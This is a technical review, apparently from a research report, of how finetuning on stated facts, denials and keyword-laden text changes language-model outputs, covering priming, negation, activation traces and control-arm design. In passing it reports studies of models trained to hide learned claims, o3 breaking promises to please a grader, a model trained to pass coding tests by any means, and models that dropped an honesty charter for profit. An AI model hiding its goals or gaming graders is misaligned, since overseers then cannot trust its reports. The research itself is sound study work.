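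On Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences, BERT's first choice was the original answer in about 4% of cases, down from about 9%, averaged over four sets of facts. Its accuracy on the affirmative sentences barely changed. Reasoning improved less consistently. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, with negation added, accuracy rose by 9 points on one dataset and by less than 2 on each of two others.

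García-Ferrero and colleagues tested what happens when the training text is all affirmative or all negated. They finetuned Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, to judge statements such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds" as true or false.

| Finetuned on | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 95.7% | about 6% |
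| Negated only | 4.5% | about 96% |
| Both | 95.5% | about 96% |

A score of 6% is far worse than guessing, so the model must have given nearly every negated statement the answer that suited its affirmative version. It had learned which answer went with which pair of nouns, and nothing in the training had required its answers to depend on "never". Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixed this, but only for forms of negation similar to those in the training data. A model trained on affirmative statements plus negations of the whole clause scored 95.8% when the negation was attached to the verb, but only 34.6% when it was attached to another part of the sentence, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

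The one-polarity result suggests that a model trained on a negated arm may ignore the negation, because a corpus of only denials has no contrast that would force the model to take the "never" in each one into account. However, Vicuna had explicit true and false labels to learn from, which text about a chatbot lacks.

More recent training methods supply that contrast without human labels. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa to tell the real next sentence in a text from the same sentence with a negation added or removed. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" makes sense and "It displayed some images" doesn't. In a separate task, the models saw only the first sentence and predicted whether the next would contain a negation. Training on the first task raised RoBERTa-base's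 accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3% on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. The share of questions it answered correctly for every edited version of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%.

Errors on Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences also fell sharply, in one case from 22.3% to 2.4%. Rezaei and Blanco warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a model can avoid the original answer by responding at random whenever a sentence contains a negation.

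Yoon and colleagues' comparison of training methods on Gemma 3 12B confirms the danger. Their own method amplifies the shift in logits that "not" already causes, until another answer wins. The required margin grows with the model's confidence in the original answer. The table gives results on five benchmarks held out from training. "Right type" means that a changed answer was still the same kind of thing, such as a city, and diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one.

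| Training | Changed its answer | Right type | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Amplified shift | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Finetuning on example answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO taught the model to avoid the original answer, but over 40% of its new answers were of the wrong type. Finetuning on examples taught it a few stock replies. When the stock reply was itself the answer to avoid, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2%.

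All these methods address negation in prompts or test sentences. A model that handles such negation well could still learn the wrong thing when it trains on denials.

### Reading a text and training on it

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions in both cases. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained a random eighth of the documents.

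One dataset described invented celebrities. For those in the test, the name always came before the description. A typical sentence identified Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose from four names. With the documents in its prompt, the model chose correctly almost every time. After finetuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing.

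For some other celebrities, the training text also gave the description first, so the model had practised predicting their names. After finetuning, it made errors by choosing those names whatever the description. This looks much like the effect in the output-layer calculation, in which training on a word in one context raises its probability in similar ones.

Other tests showed smaller gaps. When the researchers embedded facts in a large, consistent body of invented knowledge about animals and objects, models trained by finetuning alone answered reversed questions better than chance. They also beat chance on syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions follow simple word patterns. Where the documents gave only one fact about a category, putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. The study used a single model, now old, and much of its material was nonsense words. It tested reversals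 and deductions but not denials of a behaviour.

A model that interprets a sentence correctly in its prompt may not learn the same thing from training on it. When "Pangolin never answers in German" is in the prompt, the model can use the whole sentence when generating its reply. During finetuning, it only has to predict each word from the words before it. This difference could also make warnings that a text is false less effective in finetuning than in a prompt.

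Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model write out what followed from the training documents and adding these inferences to the finetuning data. Finetuning then often did as well as putting the documents in the prompt, or better. For a denial, the added text might state that Pangolin answers in English. A negated arm has to exclude positive claims of this kind.

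## How much does exposure to a word change what a model says?

Training on a text can raise the probability of its words in unrelated contexts. Sun and colleagues measured this priming effect one short text at a time, and their results show that a fair mention-only text is hard to write.

### Twelve words in 1,320 texts

The researchers chose twelve key words from four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). They generated 110 texts for each word, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The texts were of eleven kinds, ten of each, ranging from plain truth to nonsense, with the key word at or near the end.

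| Kind of text | How an example uses the key word |
|---|---|
| True facts | Average pay for a teacher differs between US states |
| Short true facts | Most US states require a teacher to have a degree |
| Dull story | A sculptor comes from Tajikistan |
| Rambling story | A sculpture should go to a museum in Tajikistan |
| Encyclopedia-style discovery | An ancient compass led early humans to haggis |
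| Story with many characters | A giant singing kumquat hands out ramen |
| Exaggerated tale from a friend | On a strange planet, spaghetti inspires cooks to use kangaroo |
| Fantastical story | A sculpture made of tree sap repels the solstice in Tajikistan |
| Invented setting | In a faraway land, spaghetti is a cuisine known for turmeric |
| Falsehood | A compass needle points to the nearest haggis |
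| Permuted words | A random string of words ends in "vermilion" |

Each text had its own training run, so a full experiment took 1,320 runs. In each run, the model trained on Wikipedia or Alpaca (a set of instructions with replies) in minibatches of eight texts. The researchers replaced one of the eight with the chosen text in 20 consecutive minibatches for Alpaca and 40 for Wikipedia. They repeated the experiment with several versions of Google's PaLM 2, with Gemma-2B and with Llama-7B.

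They then gave the model sentence openings that called for a word from the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score compares the key word's probability before and after training, averaged over these openings t:

S_prime = average over t of P_after(key | t) / P_before(key | t)

The memorisation score is the same ratio for the words c that preceded the key word in the training text:

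S_mem = P_after(key | c) / P_before(key | c)

A high priming score doesn't by itself mean a visible change in behaviour. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001% to 0.1% after one opening and from 0.01% to 0.02% after another. The ratios are 100 and 2, which average to a priming score of 51, but the model would still hardly ever write the word. To check whether behaviour visibly changed, the researchers also sampled ten-token continuations and counted how often the key word appeared. It appeared more often when the priming score was higher.

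In the main example, the model trained on a fantastical text about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. The model then used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, although nothing in the text was about skin or water pollution. One continuation described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

### Surprising words prime more

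Sun and colleagues compared eight simple measurements made before training, including a text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the key word in its context. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 10⁻³, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held for all twelve words and across the model families.

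The way the score is built doesn't explain the pattern. For any one key word, all 110 texts share the same test openings and starting model, so P_before is identical and only P_after can vary.

The output-layer calculation gives a partial explanation. A single training step raises the key word's logit by about the same amount whether the word starts at a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, but the model needs a larger total rise to learn the more surprising word. To reach a probability of 50%, the logit must rise by 11.5 from 10⁻⁵, 6.9 from 10⁻³ and 2.2 from 10%. If part of each rise carries over to similar contexts, surprising words should prime more.

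Sun and colleagues tested this idea by tracking both scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts that the model memorised faster also primed more. This did not hold in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

The threshold matters for experiments on declarative text because researchers usually choose claims that the model gives a low probability before finetuning. If the model already gave a high probability to Pangolin answering in German, the test would be uninformative. So the claims that make the clearest tests are also likely to cause the most priming.

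Priming also needs little exposure. With the text in one of every 20 minibatches, three presentations were enough for the relationship between surprise and priming to appear. When the researchers inserted two texts from different themes during the same run, each primed as much as it did alone. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data. Stray words in a prompt can still mislead a model, as Kassner and Schütze's misprimes did, but priming measured with prompts may poorly predict priming from finetuning.

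### How far the effect spreads

The priming scores above come from openings on the same theme as the key word. A colour word had a much weaker effect on openings about countries or jobs, but the effect was still present.

A similar account of forgetting suggests why. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a model's facts as entries in one shared store, where learning a new fact also disturbs old ones. The new answer determines how large the disturbance is, and the overlap between the model's representations of the new and old subjects determines which old facts it affects. Similarly, the model's state just before "vermilion" in the training text is probably closer to its state after "The color of the sand typically is" than to its state after a question about somebody's job.

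Priming the word "German" would therefore be most likely to affect a model's answer to a question that asks for a language, such as which language Pangolin speaks. It is less clear that priming the English word would make a model write in German. This makes a mention-only arm especially important when the test asks the model to name the behaviour.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the key word less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with "stepping-stone" rewriting, in which Gemini rewrote a text so that related words led up to the key word. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewrite first described them as a bright red-orange, then gave vermilion as the more accurate word. For each key word, they rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming.

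They also tried undoing the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights after training on a text. The table gives the median reduction in priming, with approximate figures for Gemma and Llama.

| Model | Stepping-stone rewriting | Dropping the largest 8% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama-7B | 50% | 50% |

Both methods left memorisation of the original text largely intact. Rewording the texts or adding text about the consequences of the claim reduced priming less than stepping stones did. This is good evidence that surprise matters, because the weaker methods also gave the model more varied text. But the score counts only the key word, so it would show an improvement if the rewritten banana text primed "red-orange" instead of "vermilion".

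A model that lost the largest 8% of its updates could still complete the original text but used the word much less elsewhere, so priming is not an unavoidable result of learning a text. This was unexpected because keeping only the largest 15% of the updates preserved both memorisation and priming, which suggested that both depended on the largest updates.

### The same words in ordinary and jumbled text

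An earlier experiment, in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), compared texts that share key words but make different claims. The researchers wrote five short passages that contradicted common knowledge, each with four to six key words. They paired each passage with a mundane version that used the same key words sensibly and a version with most of its words in random order.

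One passage claimed that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. The mundane version correctly said that mammals arose earlier than 79 million years ago. The jumbled version kept the opening words about mammals and a planet, then scrambled the rest.

After finetuning on the false passage, PaLM-8B used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and even their DNA content. The mundane and jumbled versions caused significantly less priming. The comparison used only five passages and a few test prompts, so it indicates which versions prime more but not reliably by how much.

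The mundane version also makes its key words more predictable, which by the 2025 finding should reduce priming on its own. This result therefore doesn't by itself show that priming depends on what a text asserts. Unless researchers match a claim and a mention-only text on the key word's probability, a difference in priming between them may partly reflect how surprising the word is in each.

Surprise is a less likely explanation for the jumbled version, since a word in a scrambled sentence is usually hard to predict. Another possible reason, based on the output-layer calculation, is that a training step carries over mainly to contexts with similar hidden states. Scrambled words probably produce hidden states unlike those from a normal sentence, so raising the probability of "79" after them would do little to raise it after a sensible question about mammals.

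Shuffled text may thus understate the priming that coherent text would cause. In the worked example for the four-arm design, the mention-only arm shifted the rate of German replies by 4 points, which left 10 points for the unsigned pairing of Pangolin with German. If that arm used shuffled text, and coherent text with the same words would have shifted the rate by 10 points, the unsigned pairing would account for only 4 points. The polarity estimate would stay at 6 points because it is the direct difference between the affirmed and negated arms.

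Even that estimate is reliable only if the untrained model assigns "German" about the same probability in both arms. If the probability is much lower after "always answers in" than after "never answers in", the affirmed text could prime the word more, and the extra priming would look like an effect of polarity.

A better mention-only text would be coherent, place the key word in a similar grammatical position and make it equally surprising, without describing how Pangolin replies. For example, it could give Pangolin's price and then mention a lighthouse keeper whose parrot recites the tide tables in German, so that the claim about German concerns the parrot rather than Pangolin. Shuffled text is still useful as an additional arm, but its result is best treated as a lower estimate of the effect of word exposure.

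The timing of the test matters too. In the 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, PaLM-8B retained the false passages for more than 10,000 further training steps but lost the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. If researchers train on the documents and then on ordinary conversations before testing, the mention-only effect may fade faster than the effect of the claim. The gap between the arms would then grow during training that has nothing to do with Pangolin.

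### Traces of a topic on unrelated text

Sun and colleagues inserted a single text among ordinary ones. Synthetic document finetuning can use tens of thousands of documents on one subject, and it affects text unrelated to that subject.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models finetuned on narrow material, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. A few tokens are rarely enough to show what a web page is about, so a consistent difference must come largely from the finetuning.

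To express the average difference in words, the researchers inserted it into an unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. The average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the finetuning material ranged from 20% to 80% across groups of similar models. For the documents on baking cakes, the relevant tokens included "culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations also changed its replies. When the researchers asked a cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

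Given these traces and five questions to put to each model, another language model identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they took the average difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, and replaced the finetuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. Loss on the finetuning documents rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, as it would if the constant bias had been harmful there. The web-text result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear.

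The bias also appears in the model's predictions. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of finetuned and original models on ordinary web text, listed the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position, and counted how often each one recurred. One of their finetuned models had learned 52 false claims about what reward models (the systems that score replies during training) prefer, and had then been trained to hide them. Its recurring tokens included words related to at least a third of the claims, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

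The claim about Kotlin was that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code, so even an unfavourable claim can raise the logit of its key word. Kocher and colleagues did not test denials, but a corpus about a chatbot that never answers in German has much the same topic as one about a chatbot that always does, so finetuning on either could easily create a constant bias towards that topic.

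In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group of boosted tokens was almost entirely fragments of capitalised words from the headings in the synthetic documents. This is another reason to match the arms on format as well as key words.

Such a general shift can also come before the model has learned the facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers finetuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed before it could recall almost any of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined again. When the new facts were about real entities, recall of the old facts never recovered. If a similar shift occurs in the arms of a control experiment, a single test early in training could miss most of the effect of the facts themselves, so testing at several points would help.

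### Diluting the documents

Minder and colleagues then mixed between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic training documents. Even the smallest addition substantially weakened the traces, and with the largest, steering with the remaining difference had almost no more effect than ordinary prompting. The added texts also weakened learning of the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared after the smallest addition.

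A simplified calculation shows why so little web text can help. Suppose "German" makes up 2% of the words in the Pangolin documents and 0.01% of ordinary text. A model that ignored context would do best by giving the word its average frequency in training. That average is 2% with no web text, and it only falls to about 1.8% with one web page for every ten documents of the same length.

Diluting the training data with documents about other subjects penalizes the model for ignoring context. If every document is about Pangolin, the model can raise the probability of "German" everywhere without making its predictions on the training data worse. Once the data include other subjects, its predictions on those documents get worse unless it limits the increase to text about Pangolin. Undiluted data don't impose this penalty, so a rise in German after training on them could easily come from word exposure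 alone.

Later work suggests dilution is a less dependable remedy. With two web texts for every synthetic document, the activation method had weakened, but Kocher and colleagues could still find topic words in the logits. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without unrelated data to show the same behaviour about equally often. They gave the models' activations to another language model trained to interpret them. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

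Minder and colleagues did not match their models in this way, so some of the reduction they found may have come from weaker learning. The kind of unrelated data may also matter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces, and that activations in the cake-baking models looked even less natural afterwards.

The vermilion experiments also diluted the key text heavily. It was at most one of eight texts in a minibatch, and in the most widely spaced runs the model saw it once in every 400 texts. Surprising key words still primed more than predictable ones. Training on Wikipedia articles discourages a model from writing "vermilion" everywhere, but few of those articles mention the colour of sand.

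Every arm of a control experiment needs the same dilution, and some of the added documents should resemble the test. In the Pangolin experiment, these could describe other chatbots that answer in French, Spanish or English. The model would then lose accuracy if it predicted "German" for every chatbot, so it could learn not to do that. General web pages might never teach it this.

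## Can word matching explain why stated facts shift a model's predictions?

A model trained on text saying that nearly all teachers in Italy are women may start to write about female Italian teachers because it learned the fact, or because "Italy" and "female" kept appearing together. Meinke and Evans tested this more directly than anyone else. They trained models on descriptions that conflicted with a pattern in demonstrations, then removed the shared words in several ways. They concluded that keyword matching can't explain the descriptions' effect. Their results support this for exact words, but not for looser associations between words with related meanings.

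### Refusing medical advice

In their first experiment, they finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, an open chat model from 2023, on short exchanges about body parts and household objects. When the user asked about an infected ear, the reply began with "Sorry" and refused to help. When the user asked about a broken chair, it began with "Sure" and gave advice.

There were 16 body parts and 16 objects. In each run, the researchers left four random items of each kind out of the demonstrations and gave the model only descriptions of them, in 200 wordings. The descriptions said that chatbots should answer questions about two of the four body parts and two of the four objects, and refuse questions about the other four items. The demonstrations might therefore suggest refusing a question about a knee while the descriptions said to answer it.

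Models trained on the demonstrations alone extended the pattern to the missing items with 95% accuracy. Their median probability of starting with "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

To measure what the descriptions added, the researchers defined the direction-adjusted effect (DAE). For an item x, it is

DAE = s × [ln(p_M(Sure | x) / p_M(Sorry | x)) − ln(p_D(Sure | x) / p_D(Sorry | x))].

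Here p_D is a probability from the model trained only on demonstrations, and p_M is one from the model also trained on the descriptions. The sign s is +1 if the descriptions prescribe answering and −1 if they prescribe refusing. The DAE is the change in log-odds that the descriptions cause, measured in nats (natural-log units), and is positive when the change is in the prescribed direction.

The sign s cancels any shift that is the same for every item, whether it comes from word exposure or from a single steering vector that pushes every answer the same way. If reading the descriptions raised the log-odds of "Sure" by 0.5 for every item, the DAE would rise by 0.5 for the four items with s = +1 and fall by 0.5 for the four with s = −1, leaving the average unchanged. A link between a particular item and a particular answer could still change the average.

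Over 20 runs, the average DAE was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. When the researchers also added correct descriptions of items that did appear in the demonstrations, as evidence that descriptions are reliable, the average was 0.42 ± 0.36 nats.

A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79. This raises a probability of 1% (odds of 1/99) to about 1.8% (odds of 1.79/99 = 0.018). Meinke and Evans give 3%, but that would take a shift of ln[(3/97)/(1/99)] = 1.12 nats. A shift of 0.58 nats would move a probability of 50% to 64%, so the effect is less trivial where the model is undecided. For medical questions, the model would still refuse almost every time.

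### Teachers in countries the model hasn't seen

The second experiment used a task that didn't need a chat model, so the researchers could test models of several sizes. Given a prompt such as "Teacher from Luxembourg:", the model wrote a short profile that began with "Male" or "Female", followed by a name, an age and a sentence about the person. In the 300 demonstrations, about 80% of European teachers were male and about 80% of African teachers were female, or the reverse.

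Each run also included descriptions of six countries that were missing from the demonstrations, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. For each continent, the descriptions said that almost all teachers were women in one country and men in the other. The researchers repeated the training with the two countries' descriptions swapped, and with the European and African patterns swapped, so a country's own characteristics couldn't produce a consistent effect.

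The descriptions conflicted with the pattern but not with any single demonstration. Even if most French and Spanish teachers in the demonstrations are men, Italy could still be an exception.

The main protection against word matching was to mix two kinds of description. About half affirmed the claim ("The teaching profession in Italy is largely occupied by women") and half denied its opposite ("There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy"), so words for men and women appeared about equally often with each country.

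In the notation of the four-arm design, an affirming sentence shifts the log-odds of "Female" by U + P, where U is the effect of the unsigned pairing and P is the effect of polarity. A denial pairs Italy with "male", so it shifts them by −U + P. If the two kinds of sentence are equally effective, the average shift is P, which should be zero for a model unaffected by "scarcely any".

That condition may not hold. Suppose a model ignores every denial, but the affirming sentences raise the log-odds of "Female" by 1.0 while the denials lower them by only 0.4. The average shift is +0.3, close to the shift measured in some of the GPT-3 models.

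Word order could cause such an imbalance, as the two example sentences show. The affirming one puts "women" after the country, which trains the model to predict that word from the country's name, whereas the denial puts "male" first and so doesn't train that prediction. Lampinen and colleagues found that finetuning on facts stated in one order often doesn't help a model answer questions that reverse the order. If many of the denials put the gender first, equal word counts would not guarantee equal associations. Training on the denials alone would have shown whether they raise the share of women, but Meinke and Evans always mixed the two kinds.

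### Taking the shared words away

The researchers then changed the test in four ways. The table shows the average effect in nats for models finetuned with descriptions of only the missing countries. Nearly all the effects were statistically significant.

| Test | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
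| Prompt names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "Men" and "women" replace "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Profile gives the name before the gender | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – |

The capital-city test used the models from the original experiment but replaced the country in each prompt with its capital, for instance asking for a teacher from Rome instead of Italy. The models therefore couldn't be matching the country's name from the descriptions. The effect fell by about three-quarters in Llama-2 7B and by 40% in the largest GPT-3. The remaining effect could come from an inference from Italy to Rome, or from the similar internal states that any pretrained model has for the two names, since the output-layer calculation showed that a training step carries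 over to similar states without any inference.

Another test reversed this arrangement. The descriptions named a country's largest cities but not the country, which appeared only in the prompt. The test is weak evidence for reasoning because a fact about a city doesn't imply the same fact about its country. A country can have mostly male teachers even if most teachers in one of its cities are women. Meinke and Evans consider the inference reasonable, but a loose association between city and country would produce the same result.

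Replacing "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women" removed the answer from the descriptions, but almost three-quarters of the effect remained in Llama-2 7B. This rules out the simplest form of word matching. In the output-layer calculation, a training step on "women" raises the logit of "women" and slightly lowers that of every other word, including "Female". The shift towards "Female" must therefore come from changes in earlier layers, which represent what the two words have in common. But because synonyms are close in meaning, a model could link Italy with the idea of women without storing any claim about Italy's teachers. Only the balance between affirmations and denials controls for this.

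In the last test, the profiles gave the name before the gender. Since most first names indicate a gender, the model's choice of name usually determined the gender before it reached the word "Male" or "Female". The effect could no longer come from the country's name directly making either word more likely, although an association with women in general could still make female names more likely.

This result is less solid than the others. The researchers trained each version of Llama-2 7B only once, with descriptions of 12 countries, and sampled 1,000 profiles per country. They excluded samples in which the model recited a description instead of writing a profile. For some countries, every profile had the same gender, which gives infinite log-odds, so the researchers capped the rates at 99.9%. A single country that moved from 50% to the cap would shift by 6.9 nats, which would add 0.58 to the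 average over 12 countries, two-thirds of the reported effect.

Each of these tests also keeps part of the original link. The city tests keep the gender words, and the synonym test keeps the country's name. A stricter test would combine all the changes, for example by describing the women who teach in Milan and then asking for a teacher from Italy, starting with the teacher's name.

A third task, on weather reports, gave mixed results. The demonstrations became rainier from January to October, and the descriptions said that one of the two missing months was sunny and the other rainy. The average effect on the largest GPT-3 was 0.34 ± 0.17 nats, enough to move a 20% probability to 26%. When the reports alternated between sunny and rainy years, there was no effect (−0.01 ± 0.22). A link between a year and the word "rainy" should be as easy to learn as one between November and "rainy", so simple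 word matching doesn't predict this failure. But there were only four runs, and a model may treat numbers such as 2031 and 2032 so similarly that opposite descriptions of them cancel out.

### The effect of model size

Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because Berglund and colleagues had found that larger models were better at acting on them. The largest GPT-3 model is over 400 times the size of the smallest, but it showed an effect of only 0.52 nats, compared with 0.31 for the smallest. The second-smallest model showed the weakest effect. Adding correct descriptions of the demonstrated countries removed most of the trend, with effects of 0.61, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64 nats from the smallest model to the largest. The larger Llama model responded less than the smaller one.

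The trend is clearer in the synonym test, where the effect in GPT-3 rose steadily with model size, from 0.02 to 0.35 nats. The smallest model may have relied almost entirely on the exact words "male" and "female", while larger ones learned something closer to their meaning. However, even the smallest model reached 0.31 nats when the training text included the extra descriptions, so it could generalise beyond the exact words with that training text.

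Llama-2 7B responded four times as strongly as the GPT-3 model of about the same size. The researchers had to train GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, with different settings, so the gap is weak evidence about the models themselves. But it suggests that the training procedure can matter more than size.

### Asking which chatbot wrote the replies

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) removed the key words from the prompt and used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They finetuned it on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. Two were Berglund and colleagues' Pangolin and Albatross, though this version of Albatross answers only with a wrong "yes" or "no". The third, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. None of the training text showed these behaviours.

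The researchers then put replies in one chatbot's style into the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaves. This tests abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. After one or more German replies, the model called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The prompt contained neither "Pangolin" nor a statement that the replies were in German, so the model had to connect the German text to the name.

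The model also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any examples, so the descriptions alone had made the name a common answer, much as priming would. The German replies accounted for the further rise of at least 35 points. The model didn't reliably identify Albatross or Axolotl from their replies, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing replies in Axolotl's style than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

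In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while a control model not trained on them needed all seven. Initially, the model trained on the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often. The rate fell after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth, even though the model was using more words that begin with vowels. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training.

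Imran and colleagues offer an associative explanation. Training may have given "Pangolin" and "answers in German" similar internal representations, so that German text activates the name. Some of their training questions went in this direction, asking which chatbot suits users who want German and giving Pangolin as the answer. They propose, but didn't test, two questions that association alone shouldn't be able to answer: which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, and whether the model is named after an amphibian.

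The control model also differs too much from the trained models to show whether word matching explains the shift. It wasn't finetuned on descriptions of any kind, so it lacked the claims, the key words and the practice with short answers. The researchers noticed that this practice shortened the trained models' replies, and they don't know how that affected the results. A mention-only arm, finetuned on text that uses the key words without making the claims, would be a better control.

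### The same words with the roles exchanged

The experiments by Højmark and colleagues come closer to a matched control because their two sets of documents contain the same authorities and preferences, but differ in which authority has which preference. Besides the early version of o3 discussed above, they tested a version from late in its reinforcement learning. This later version broke its promise 87% of the time after finetuning on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after finetuning on documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

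Their measure compares two models trained in opposite directions. The DAE averages the shifts in each direction from a common baseline, so it is comparable to half the log-odds gap between their two models. Half the gap is 2.1 nats in the late version and 0.4 in the early one, compared with 0.58 for Llama-2's medical advice. Stated facts can therefore have a large effect on a stronger model, at least after training on about 20 million tokens of documents.

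Because the word counts are equal, simple exposure to "honesty" or "task" can't have caused this gap. The documents do pair "grader" with a different preference in each set, and a model could learn that pairing as an association. If such associations were the whole explanation, models given the same documents should respond alike, but two models did not. The researchers gave documents about Python style to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and to a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means. The documents said that the grader prefers one way of building lists and another authority prefers the alternative, or the reverse. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the copy.

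The copy seems to give more weight to the grader's preferences, so it uses the information more. Word association can partly explain this too. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, unlike the models in *Tell, Don't Show*. A model that often writes about graders in its reasoning adds the word "grader" to its own prompt, which may trigger the associated style.

In earlier trials with documents about only one authority, models shifted towards the described style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named. Word exposure would produce this pattern, but the models' written reasoning suggested an inference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented EU law that favoured one style, and reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply. Setting two authorities against each other prevents this inference from affecting the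 result.

### Answers that aren't in the text

Word association can only supply answers that the training text or the model's earlier knowledge links to the words in the question. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) used a task without such links. They trained models on the source code of invented functions, each a short series of arithmetic steps under a made-up name, and asked what a function returns for a given number. If the code doubles a number and subtracts 7, the answer for 30 is 53, but "53" needn't appear near the function's name in the training text.

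Models could learn to do this, even without writing out the steps. Trained with the researchers' method, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B learned about as much from one piece of code as from 100 worked examples, but it was less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt.

Training on the code alone wasn't enough. The models also had to see both code and worked examples for other functions, either before or after reading the code for the tested functions. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that descriptions of chatbots worked best alongside demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks. The extra examples presumably teach a model how descriptions relate to behaviour. In a control experiment, affirmed text may therefore have a weak effect because the model lacked such examples, not because it failed to learn the claim.

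These results show that training on a text can teach a model more than associations between the text's words. They don't show how a model treats "not", because a function isn't a claim that someone can affirm or deny.

### Descriptions against demonstrations in newer models

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) combined far more descriptive text with demonstrations. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of one set, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice.

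In test cases where the motives conflict, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose the most profitable option 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. The crews' names were random, so the model couldn't pick the right crew by matching words from the documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples that favoured profit. The model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Meinke and Evans also found that demonstrations had more influence than descriptions, and this was still true here with a much larger volume of documents.

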